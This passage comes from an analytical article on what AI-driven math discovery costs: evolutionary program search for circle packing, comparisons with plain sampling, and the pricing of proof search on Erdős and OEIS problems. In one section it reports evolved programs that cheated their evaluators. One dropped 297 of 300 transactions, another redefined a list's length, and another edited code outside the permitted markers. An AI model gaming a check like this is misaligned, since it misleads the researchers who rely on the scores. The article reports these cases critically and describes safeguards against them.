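| 4 | Start from hexagonal patterns | $1.00 | 59.90 | New champion |
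| 5 | Parallel searches that exchange packings | $1.72 | 59.96 | New champion |
| 6 | Remove part of a packing and rebuild it | $1.43 | 59.96 | Rejected |
| 7 | More starting patterns | $2.02 | 59.97 | New champion |
| 8 | More exact final adjustment | $3.22 | 59.97 | New champion |
| 9 | Slide parts of the pattern | $2.31 | 59.97 | New champion |
| 10 | Screen packings with a cheap estimate | $2.61 | 59.97 | Rejected |
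| 11 | Faster final adjustment | $1.95 | 59.97 | Rejected |
| 12 | Move weak circles into new gaps | $3.80 | 59.98 | New champion |
| 13 | Switch between versions of the problem | $2.70 | 59.97 | Rejected |
| 14 | Start from patterns of rows | $2.72 | 59.98 | Rejected |

Iterations 1 to 5 cost $4.96 and raised the total by 0.57, or $8.70 per unit of increase. The next nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02, or about $1,138 per unit. Because the log rounds totals to two decimals, the second rate could be anywhere from about $760 to $2,280, but even the low end is more than 80 times the first rate. The average cost of a call also rose, from $1.24 for the four paid calls in the first phase to $2.53 in the second.

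Iteration 4 was the best value, with a gain of 0.24 for $1.00. Good packings of a hundred circles contain large regular regions, which searches that start from random positions have trouble finding.

Sander calls the model's ideas "genuine algorithmic innovations, not parameter tuning". They did change the algorithm, but "innovations" is too strong for at least some of them, because the paper's background section lists penalty methods, linear programming and repeated shaking (basin hopping) among the techniques the best solvers already use. The model contributed by choosing known techniques and combining them into a program that worked.

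### When to stop

Sander proposes stopping a run automatically when the last four iterations have produced no new champion or have together raised the total by less than 0.01. This rule would have ended the run after iteration 9, saving $13.77, about half the cost, and giving up 0.006 of the final total.

A stopping rule like this is clearly worth having, though the estimated saving comes from the same single run that suggested the rule. The threshold also has to fit the problem. On 26 circles, AlphaEvolve improved on the human record by only about 0.002, so a search that stopped at gains below 0.01 could have ended before finding that improvement.

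### The seed had already won

Sander's results table gives the iteration in which a program first beat the old value for each of the ten records. In every row it is iteration 0, the seed, so the money spent on the model went to improving packings that already beat the old records.

The seed is a fairly standard program. It starts from many random layouts, lets circles overlap at a penalty, and reduces that penalty with L-BFGS-B, an off-the-shelf optimizer. Linear programming then finds the best radii for the resulting centres. Sander doesn't say who wrote the seed. The acknowledgements thank MoltFire, an AI assistant, for help with infrastructure, analysis and the manuscript, and Specht credits MoltFire alongside Sander in Packomania's update log. If a model wrote the seed, the $27.72 leaves out the cost of the program that first beat the records.

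### How weak the old records were

Anyone could have beaten four of the ten old records by adding small circles to the old 101-circle packing. Every packing has gaps between its circles, and a tiny extra circle in one of them raises the sum, so the best sum for 102 circles must be higher than the best sum for 101. Yet the old record was 5.164 for 101 circles and only 5.055 for 102. The old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below 5.164.

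The old records look just as weak when compared with a grid. Ten rows of ten circles, each with a radius of 0.05, score exactly 5. The gap between four neighbouring circles has room for another with a radius of 0.0207, so filling two of these gaps gives 102 circles and a score of 5.041. The old record for 102 circles was 0.3% higher. For nine of the ten sizes, the old record beat this construction by less than 1%. Only the 101-circle record was clearly better, by 2.9%.

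Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was offline from 2012 until July 23, 2026, which helps explain the neglect. The table had first covered every size from 1 to 100 in about 2011, and it returned six weeks before Sander's first submission. Specht's update log has no entry for any of the ten sizes before that submission, so it is unclear who set the old values or when.

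The totals for the ten sizes separate the contributions. The seed's figure is an estimate, which subtracts the best sums for 26 and 32 circles from its total of 59.39:

| Packings | Sum of the ten scores |
|---|---|
| Grid of 100 circles, with extra circles in the gaps | 51.367 |
| Old records | 51.814 |
| Seed program | about 53.81 |
| End of Sander's run | 54.406 |
| Packomania in early October 2026 | 54.416 |

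The seed gained about 2.0 over the old records and the search added about 0.6, so the search supplied a little under a quarter of the improvement. The model's contribution may be even smaller, because a program that tries many random layouts usually improves with more time, and Sander reports no test in which the seed ran for the whole night.

In the same run, Discovery Loop matched or came within a millionth of the best known sums for 26 and 32 circles, two sizes with strong records, but beat neither. That is a good result for such a small system and suggests that the evolved program was competitive. It also suggests that the ten records came from the choice of sizes. Gains of 2.4% to 5.4% on those records, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.07% on 26 circles, are a sign that few people had tried those sizes.

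### Finding more records like these

Checking a table for weak entries costs almost nothing. On September 4, a day after Sander's second submission, Henrik Tallbacka found a gap in the published packing of 103 circles and added a circle there, setting a new record for 104.

Similar opportunities remained a month later. In Packomania's table from early October, the record for 385 circles exceeded the one for 384 by only 0.0014. The circles in the 384-circle packing have an average radius of about 0.027, and a circle of radius 0.004 fits in the gap between three touching circles of that size. Adding one circle to the 384-circle packing would therefore almost certainly have beaten the record for 385. The difference was probably so small because a contributor improved the 384-circle packing on September 30, a day after the last update for 385.

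A record's age isn't a reliable guide to its strength either. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes how an agent built on Claude beat a 27-circle record from 2011. The table had been offline for most of those years, so the record's survival doesn't show that many people had tried and failed to beat it. The new record was a 0.023% improvement, much smaller than Sander's, and still stood in early October.

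As in Sander's run, the first program was already good enough to reach the new record. It cost about $2.48, and Cognizant's team found that it succeeded in 10% of attempts. Spending about $12 more to improve it raised the rate to 14%. Cognizant concludes that the extra spending made the program more reliable, but the team ran each version only 50 times, so the difference is five successes versus seven and could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it reduces the expected number of attempts only from ten to about seven, and each extra attempt uses only processor time. The record-breaking loop was also one of six that the team ran in parallel. If all six cost about the same, the experiment cost roughly $87.

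Some of these gains don't need a language model. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose optimization software fairly direct mathematical descriptions of several packing problems, including circles in squares, and obtained improved solutions. A low price for a record found with a language model is therefore weak evidence for the method unless someone has first tried general-purpose software on the same problem.

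### How long the records lasted

Packomania's log lists ten new candidates from Sander on September 2 and another set for the same sizes on September 3. The first set's description mentions basin hopping and a final adjustment by SLSQP, which matches the program from iteration 1. If that program produced the first set, those accepted records cost only $1.19 in logged model spending.

Other contributors soon beat most of these records. Zeeshan Tariq submitted better packings for 102 and 114 circles on September 12. On September 20, Jean-René Denoual beat several more with a batch that contained 55 better packings and 151 packings for sizes that had no entry. By the end of the month, Sander held only the records for 106 and 109 circles. Packomania last updated the table on November 13, so those two may have been beaten since.

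The eight packings that replaced Sander's were only 0.003% to 0.09% better, and 0.010 better in total. Sander's results were therefore close to what a month of open competition could achieve, and most of that quality came from the search, since the seed's packings were about 0.6 worse in total. The later iterations also look less wasteful, because stopping early under the stopping rule would have lost 0.006, more than half of the total margin by which the eight records were beaten. Stopping early is sensible for someone who wants to beat a neglected record once, but holding the record against active competitors may depend on the expensive last improvements.

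### Mixed-integer programming

Sander also tried the system on problems from MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programming problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Code generation failed in 75% of attempts, compared with one of 14 on circle packing. Sander takes this as a sign that the approach is sensitive to the complexity of the problem.

The paper gives no price for the MIPLIB experiment. If each reply cost $2.13, as in the circle-packing run, and 75% of replies failed, each working program would cost about $8.50, assuming Anthropic charged for the failures. A $30 budget would then buy three or four working programs, compared with about 14 if none failed, and some of those might not improve on the champion.

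## Does evolution beat plain sampling for the same money?

Evolutionary search spends much of its budget on showing the model earlier programs. Independent sampling avoids that expense. It generates many programs from the problem description alone and keeps the best. Two 2026 studies compared the approaches on equal budgets, one measured in dollars and the other in tokens. On most of the problems tested, evolution did no better than simpler methods or led by only a few percent. But in mathematics, an improvement of a few percent can be enough to set a record. Evolution's lead also depends on which model is used.

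### Two simple methods with $20 each

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 programs. The budget was generous for the field, since the original ShinkaEvolve run on circle packing cost about $12.

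The two simple methods are independent sampling and sequential sampling. In sequential sampling, the model first writes 20 programs from the problem description. For each program in the next round, the software randomly picks three that ran successfully in the previous round and adds them to the prompt with their scores. This lets the model build on earlier work, but the software doesn't favor programs with higher scores. After ten rounds, the process starts over.

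| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
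| Distance ratio, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of nine problems, tied on two and lost on two. It beat sequential sampling on three, tied on two and lost on four.

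The comparison changes when only results that beat the best value known before AlphaEvolve are counted. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each had four, and independent sampling had two. With $180 spent on each method, each success cost $45 for ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling and $90 for independent sampling. On this measure, showing the model earlier programs helped, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate way of choosing them did not help further.

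The simple methods were also faster because they can run many of their model calls at once. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The comparison seems fair to ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, and the system's lead developer helped with the runs. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted its settings, because the defaults did worse. The main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, since testing all three methods cost more than $70 per problem.

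Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?* and found that single runs can be misleading. On a task about planning data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX had the worst average for a single run but the best result from 40. On circle packing, EvoX averaged 2.614 per run, which is below the human record, while its best run of 40 reached 2.6360. ShinkaEvolve's one run per problem could have been lucky or unlucky by a similar amount.

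### Hints and search spaces

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and considering the SLSQP solver. Gideoni and colleagues found the best packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that only described the problem. If every run cost the same, the advice would have cut the cost per success by two thirds. Three runs per prompt are too few to be sure that the advice helped, because a result this favorable to it would occur one time in five even if it made no difference.

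The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, to 2.626 for independent sampling and 2.621 for sequential sampling when they used ShinkaEvolve's prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints are meant to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. But independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 programs when the prompt included an exact routine for finding the best radii for fixed centres. The circle-packing systems priced earlier used different prompts, so the hints probably explain some of the differences in their prices.

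The search space affected the results more than the method did. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For every function that meets certain conditions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform is at least some constant C. Any such function therefore gives an upper bound on C.

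AlphaEvolve's version of the problem builds f from four polynomials of a standard family, multiplied by a bell curve. One of the conditions fixes a coefficient, leaving three to choose. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521. Because there are so few coefficients to adjust, the tie is weak evidence about which method searches better.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the largest would otherwise have had a leading coefficient of 2^28, or about 268 million, and coefficients that large cause numerical errors. For the same $20, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482. The original search had improved the earlier bound by 0.0002, and the new search space improved it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much. This gain came from changes made by people who understood the problem, and the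 $20 does not include their time.

When Gideoni and colleagues shrank the search space by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods did worse and stopped at 2.514.

### Equal programs or equal tokens

Researchers usually test whether evolution helps by comparing it with independent sampling at the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues argue that this favors evolution, because each of its programs uses more tokens. They replayed the logs of 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) and five tasks. Each run had 200 proposals. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

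In these runs, a proposal averaged 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent sample, whose prompt stays the same length, took 4,000 to 6,000. A proposal's prompt includes earlier programs, so it grows as the model adds code to them.

To compare the methods at equal cost, Oved and colleagues plotted each run's best score against the tokens it had used so far. For each budget, they let evolution split the tokens among as many runs as gave the best result, and they gave independent sampling as many programs as the same tokens would buy. The table shows how far ahead the three evolutionary systems were on each task, after the removal of programs that cheated:

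| Task | Tokens per proposal, relative to a sample | Evolution's lead with equal programs | Evolution's lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 times | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloud data transfers | 5.8 times | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 times | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 times | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Running language models on servers | 4.8 times | 0% | 0% |

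At equal numbers of tokens, evolution led plain sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of counting programs instead of tokens. Their figures support a weaker claim, because evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs even at equal numbers of programs, so counting tokens added only one pair.

Extra samples made so little difference because the results of independent sampling had mostly levelled off. The last doubling of the sampling budget added nothing on circle packing, less than 0.5% on two other tasks, 1.4% on Heilbronn triangles and 3.6% on cloud data transfers. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the proposals in evolution's logs. Evolution was still improving at that point, so a larger budget would probably have increased its lead.

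Spending equal tokens also differs from spending equal money, because most of the extra tokens in a proposal are probably input, which is cheaper than output. Suppose a sample has 1,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, and a proposal has 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the sample costs 2.1 cents and the proposal 4.5 cents. The proposal uses five times as many tokens but costs about twice as much. A comparison in dollars would probably give results between the last two columns of the table.

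### When a small lead matters

A 4% lead is substantial in circle packing. The best known packings score about 2.636, so if an evolutionary system was 4% ahead, independent sampling had reached at most about 2.55. A plain grid of 25 circles with one more in a gap scores 2.541. With GPT-5 mini, then, the 4% lead covers nearly the whole difference between that grid's score and the record. More samples would not have eliminated the lead, since the last doubling of the sample count added nothing.

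Gideoni and colleagues got much closer, reaching 2.632 by independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a different prompt. Changing the model or prompt can apparently replace much of what evolution does on this problem, though 2.632 still falls short of the human record.

Evolution had its clearest advantage on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's version has 11 points, which form 165 triangles. Moving a point to enlarge the smallest triangle changes 44 others, any of which may become the new smallest. A good arrangement probably needs many rounds of adjustment, which fits Oved and colleagues' explanation that editing a good program keeps improving the results on this problem for a long time.

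The $20 comparison supports the same conclusion. Independent sampling was 6% behind ShinkaEvolve on Heilbronn triangles, its largest shortfall on any of the nine problems. Sequential sampling did better than both and matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365. The improvement here seems to come from revising earlier programs, and choosing those programs at random was good enough.

Oved and colleagues repeated parts of their study with two other models. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn triangles, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they tested on the three computing tasks, it led by 6% to 59%. On cloud data transfers, where evolution had been roughly level with sampling, all three evolutionary systems led by more than 50%. Across all three models, evolution led by 5% or less on 13 of 30 pairs, so the figure of 12 out of 15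 reflects GPT-5 mini more than evolutionary search in general.

FunSearch's ablation is further evidence for evolution, because the runs without evolution ended much further from a full admissible set. Even if the test compared runs with the same number of programs rather than the same number of tokens, the difference in cost was probably small, since FunSearch's prompts contained only two short functions.

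### A false fivefold gain

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, evolution's largest lead was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored about five times as high as independent sampling. The task is to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish quickly, and the score is 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + total time).

EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best took 46 units and scored 21,277, because it scheduled only one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297. The evaluator checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. After Oved and colleagues required all 300 transactions, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2%.

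Independent sampling can produce a cheating program too, but evolution also spreads it. The cheat has a high score, so the search keeps choosing it as a parent and spends the rest of the budget revising it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a second AI agent reads each program that passes the evaluator and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This adds the cost of an agent session for each program that passes. Checking that the schedule contains all 300 transactions would cost almost nothing, but someone has to think of adding that check.

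Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program at the top, so a researcher who made one or two runs would probably have missed the flaw. The flaw also affects some of the advice in *Evolution or Illusion?*, which cites AdaEvolve's peak after 40 proposals on this task as evidence that longer runs waste money. But the program at that peak exploited the flaw, so the early peak probably reflects how quickly AdaEvolve found it.

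The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn triangles check the finished object, and the audit found no cheating there. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports frequent cheating in other mathematical searches, in which 11 mathematicians ran about 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one case the program created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. One participant said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Participants often ran a short trial, fixed the problem and started again. A full account of costs would include those trials.

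OpenEvolve does not enforce the markers around editable code when the model submits edits, so they do not always protect the rest of the file. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a run that raised its score by changing code outside the markers. Recomputing the score with a separate checker, as Sander did for the circle records, is safer than relying on the markers.

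### Keeping only the best program

A simple compromise between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system is to keep revising the best program found so far. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a version with no archive. In each round, the model writes up to 512 separate edits of the current best program, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well.

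With the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, this procedure reached 2.635983 on circle packing after 14 rounds, or 7,168 programs. With another small model, it lowered the Erdős minimum overlap bound to 0.380898, which beats AlphaEvolve's result but not TTT-Discover's. Beck and colleagues compared it with repeatedly editing the original seed program, using the same number of model replies. Carrying the best program forward gave better results on circle packing and a better top result on minimum overlap. The two methods did equally well on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. Several additions to the procedure, including keeping a group of top programs and taking measures to keep programs diverse, did not improve results on minimum overlap.

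A simple method can still be expensive. The circle-packing run took four and a half hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 36 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $110, compared with less than $2 in model charges for FrugalEvo's best run. Beck and colleagues say they were not trying to minimize the number of programs.

A larger test supports their view of complex systems. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 ways of organizing a search on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model replies. Its baseline also revises the best program so far. The strongest alternative revised a random earlier program 20% of the time, but its advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Full versions of OpenEvolve ranked last, and their only notable gain was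 on Heilbronn triangles, again the problem where evolution helps most.

Gupta and colleagues did not test independent sampling, so their results compare ways of organizing a search but don't show whether to search at all. They also gave each method the same number of replies rather than the same number of tokens. OpenEvolve puts extra programs in its prompts, so it probably cost more per reply.

Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested ten versions of an AI agent that writes programs to find patterns in DNA. Seven failed to beat the best of 15 independent attempts, and the most elaborate version did worse than those attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. A minimal version, which was given little more than the task and its last attempt, clearly beat the independent attempts. Its lead disappeared on new data because the score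 used in the search was a proxy for performance on real DNA. A search for a mathematical record avoids this problem if the evaluator measures the object itself.

Someone with a fixed budget also has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. On one task in *Evolution or Illusion?*, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best split without first trying many splits.

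One partial answer is to drop weak runs early. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well. They simulated starting 12 different searches and keeping five at the quarter mark, two at the halfway mark and one at the three-quarter mark. This uses as many model replies as five complete runs. The average score was 85.75% (higher is better), compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline.

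## Proof search on 353 Erdős problems: a rival method and its price

Program search can settle a question only when a single object answers it. Many open problems instead need a proof that covers infinitely many cases. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported solving 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős by using language models to search for such proofs in a form that a computer can check. The quoted price of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only the solved problems. OpenAI later got hundreds of results by prompting a model directly, and also disclosed only part of the cost.

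### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. An evaluator of the kind used in program search could test a million pairs of even numbers without proving that the sum of two even numbers is always even. A Lean proof represents the numbers as 2m and 2n and derives that their sum is 2(m + n), which covers every pair. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from what came before. The word "sorry" marks a gap and lets an unfinished proof compile, but a finished proof can't contain it.

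Lean checks the statement as written, which may not be the one mathematicians intended. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof agent developed at Meta that found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved more than 20 years ago. The Lean statement was false because it left out a hypothesis. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem, and quoted prices don't include that person's time.

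Checking a proof takes much less time than writing it. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proof service in which the model's writing took 86% of the running time and Lean's checking took 9%. With an open-weight model, the service spent an average of 17 cents in token charges per problem on a set of undergraduate competition problems, including failed attempts, but research problems cost far more.

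### DeepMind's agents

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compares several versions of the AlphaProof Nexus system. The basic agent starts with a Lean file that contains the statement and a gap where the proof should be. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes some of the proof, Lean returns any errors, and the model revises until Lean accepts a complete proof or the attempt reaches its limit.

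The strongest agent has an evolutionary component, which *OEIS Open* (2026) describes as an AlphaEvolve-style search over a shared population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but have gaps. The model takes a sketch from the population and edits it over several rounds of feedback from Lean. It can also send a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialized DeepMind system that searches possible proof steps.

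FunSearch's developers had excluded theorem proving because a partly correct proof has no obvious score. Counting the remaining gaps wouldn't help much, since the last gap may contain the whole difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, AlphaProof Nexus instead has a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, judge proof sketches for plausibility and novelty, and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Lean still checks the proofs, so a bad judgment can waste money but can't cause a false proof to be accepted.

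Besides the nine Erdős problems, DeepMind's system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A typical OEIS conjecture is that a formula holds for every term of a sequence. For example, Moalla and colleagues' agent later proved the conjecture that a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4) for every n from 4 onwards. Computing more terms can refute such a formula but never prove it.

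When Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried the basic agent, it also proved all nine Erdős results, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The strongest agent used both evolution and AlphaProof, so its advantage over the basic agent can't be credited to evolution alone.

That advantage soon shrank. Moalla and colleagues built h1, another simple loop, which adds tools for searching Lean's library and regularly condenses what the model has learned into a summary. They tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the six Erdős problems for which DeepMind had published separate results. All three systems in the table solved five of these at least once:

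| System | Average success rate on the five problems | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's strongest agent | 76% | $317 |
| DeepMind's basic agent, up to three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

Even DeepMind's basic agent was cheaper than the strongest one here, at almost the same success rate. The strongest agent kept its lead on the sixth problem, number 125, where all sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean timed out. As with program search, a simple loop did about as well as an elaborate one on most problems, but not on this harder one.

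### What "per problem" means

DeepMind's figure of a few hundred dollars is the average cost of a success and leaves out most failures. Moalla and colleagues, who used the same convention for the table above, explain that attempts at a problem are put into groups. The cost of a group that finds a proof includes everything spent on its attempts up to that point, while a group that finds nothing is left out of the average. The average therefore excludes all the money spent on the 344 Erdős problems that the system did not solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable took significant computation. Their cost figures also omit AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem.

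If all 353 problems had cost $300 each, the total would have been $105,900, or about $11,800 per solved problem. AlphaProof would add roughly $2,350 per solved problem. The true figure is probably higher still, because failed attempts run up costs until they reach their limit, while successful ones stop when they find a proof.

The h1 results give a rough idea of how much higher. Counting failed attempts raises h1's average cost on the five problems from $121 to $138. Since 17.5% of attempts failed, a failed attempt must have cost about $220, or 1.8 times as much as a successful one. If the same ratio held for DeepMind, each solved Erdős problem cost about $21,000, not counting AlphaProof. This is a guess based on a different system's results on much easier problems, but it shows how poor a measure the $300 is of the whole project's cost.

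A few hard problems can also account for much of the cost. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 competition problems for about $6,160. Solving the last two, one of them after a correction to its Lean statement, cost an estimated $5,839 more.

### Why the number attempted matters

Suppose one team solves nine problems out of ten and another solves nine out of 353, and both spend $300 on every problem. Both can truthfully report spending $300 on each problem they solved, but once failed attempts are included, the cost per success is $333 for the first team and about $11,800 for the second. Anyone deciding whether to try a new problem therefore needs to know how many problems were attempted as much as what each one cost.

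The number of problems attempted also needs a clear definition. In an earlier DeepMind project, an agent called Aletheia wrote proofs in ordinary language for Erdős problems, 700 of which a database listed as open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia had found in the existing literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own. The success rate is therefore 6.5% (13 of 200), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.6% (4 of 700), depending on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Counting four successes instead of 13 more than triples the cost per success.

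A fixed list of problems removes much of this ambiguity. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems with no known solution as of August 2026. A spending cap also helps. *OEIS Open* limited its agent to $50 per conjecture on its full set. At that cap, a system with DeepMind's OEIS success rate of 44 in 492 would spend at most about $560 per proved conjecture.

These averages don't show what it would cost to solve a particular problem. Someone who spends $11,800 on a chosen Erdős problem may not solve it, because the nine solved problems were probably among the easiest of the 353 for this kind of agent.

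### What OpenAI disclosed

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. That averages about $200 per problem, which buys at most 6.7 million output tokens at Sol's price of $30 per million. Outsiders couldn't have bought the same search at that price, because the model that found the solutions was an unreleased version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

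OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection" and doesn't say how many problems the model tried. Willison (2026) noticed the omission on the day of the release, though he misread the $2,000 as the cost of each solution. The $2,000 also excludes two later stages, in which people used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts and the model then translated every proof into Lean.

Translating the proofs into Lean may have cost more than finding them. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that computing costs average $110 to solve a problem and $940 to put the solution into Lean. At that average, the ten Lean proofs would have cost $9,400, nearly five times the disclosed amount. Binder's estimates are very uncertain, since the companies release little of the necessary data and the solving average rests on nine problems. That average also excludes outliers such as OpenAI's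 solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on that problem for 88 hours, at a cost Binder estimates at $2.7 million.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it said it had attempted. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI said each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing but gave no dollar figure. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

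If the unsuccessful problems used as much computing as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 problems with a result. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of those, which would put the cost of each full solution at about $1,700 to $17,000.

These sums leave a lot out. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and the three hours don't appear to include writing them. Mathematicians have to check the rest, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The most famous result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing than average. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't easily repeat the others to measure the cost.

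The table compares these cases with two examples of program search from earlier sections. Its last column assumes that failures cost as much as successes.

| Case | Reported or estimated price | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search: FrugalEvo with GPT models, 26 circles | up to $2 per run | 3 of 3 runs | up to $2 |
| Program search: TTT-Discover, three inequalities | about $500 per run | 2 of 3 problems | about $750 |
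| Proof search: DeepMind, Erdős problems | a few hundred dollars per solved problem | 9 of 353 | about $11,800 at $300 each |
| Direct prompting: OpenAI, August | about $200 per solved problem | 10 of an unknown number | unknown |
| Direct prompting: OpenAI, October | very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result | 372 of about 4,000 | about $1,100 to $10,800 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the problems differ too much. Beating AlphaEvolve's circle packing by a few thousandths of a percent is a far smaller achievement than answering a question that a field has worked on for decades.

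### Which method suits which problem

Program search is still the obvious choice when the answer is a finite object and the score reflects small improvements, as with circle packings, step functions for the minimum overlap problem, and cap sets in a fixed dimension. Most of the work on these problems is numerical computation, and a proof agent such as h1 has no tools for it. Program search also avoids the cost of translating the finished object into Lean or reviewing it at length.

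Models that reason directly now have the advantage on statements about every dimension, size or possible object. AlphaEvolve's record in matrix multiplication is one algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices, whereas *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone* (Deutscher, 2026) describes October papers on the theoretical limit to how fast matrix multiplication can become. Similarly, a search for sphere arrangements can show that a dense packing exists, while the August results include new upper bounds on the density of any packing in high dimensions.

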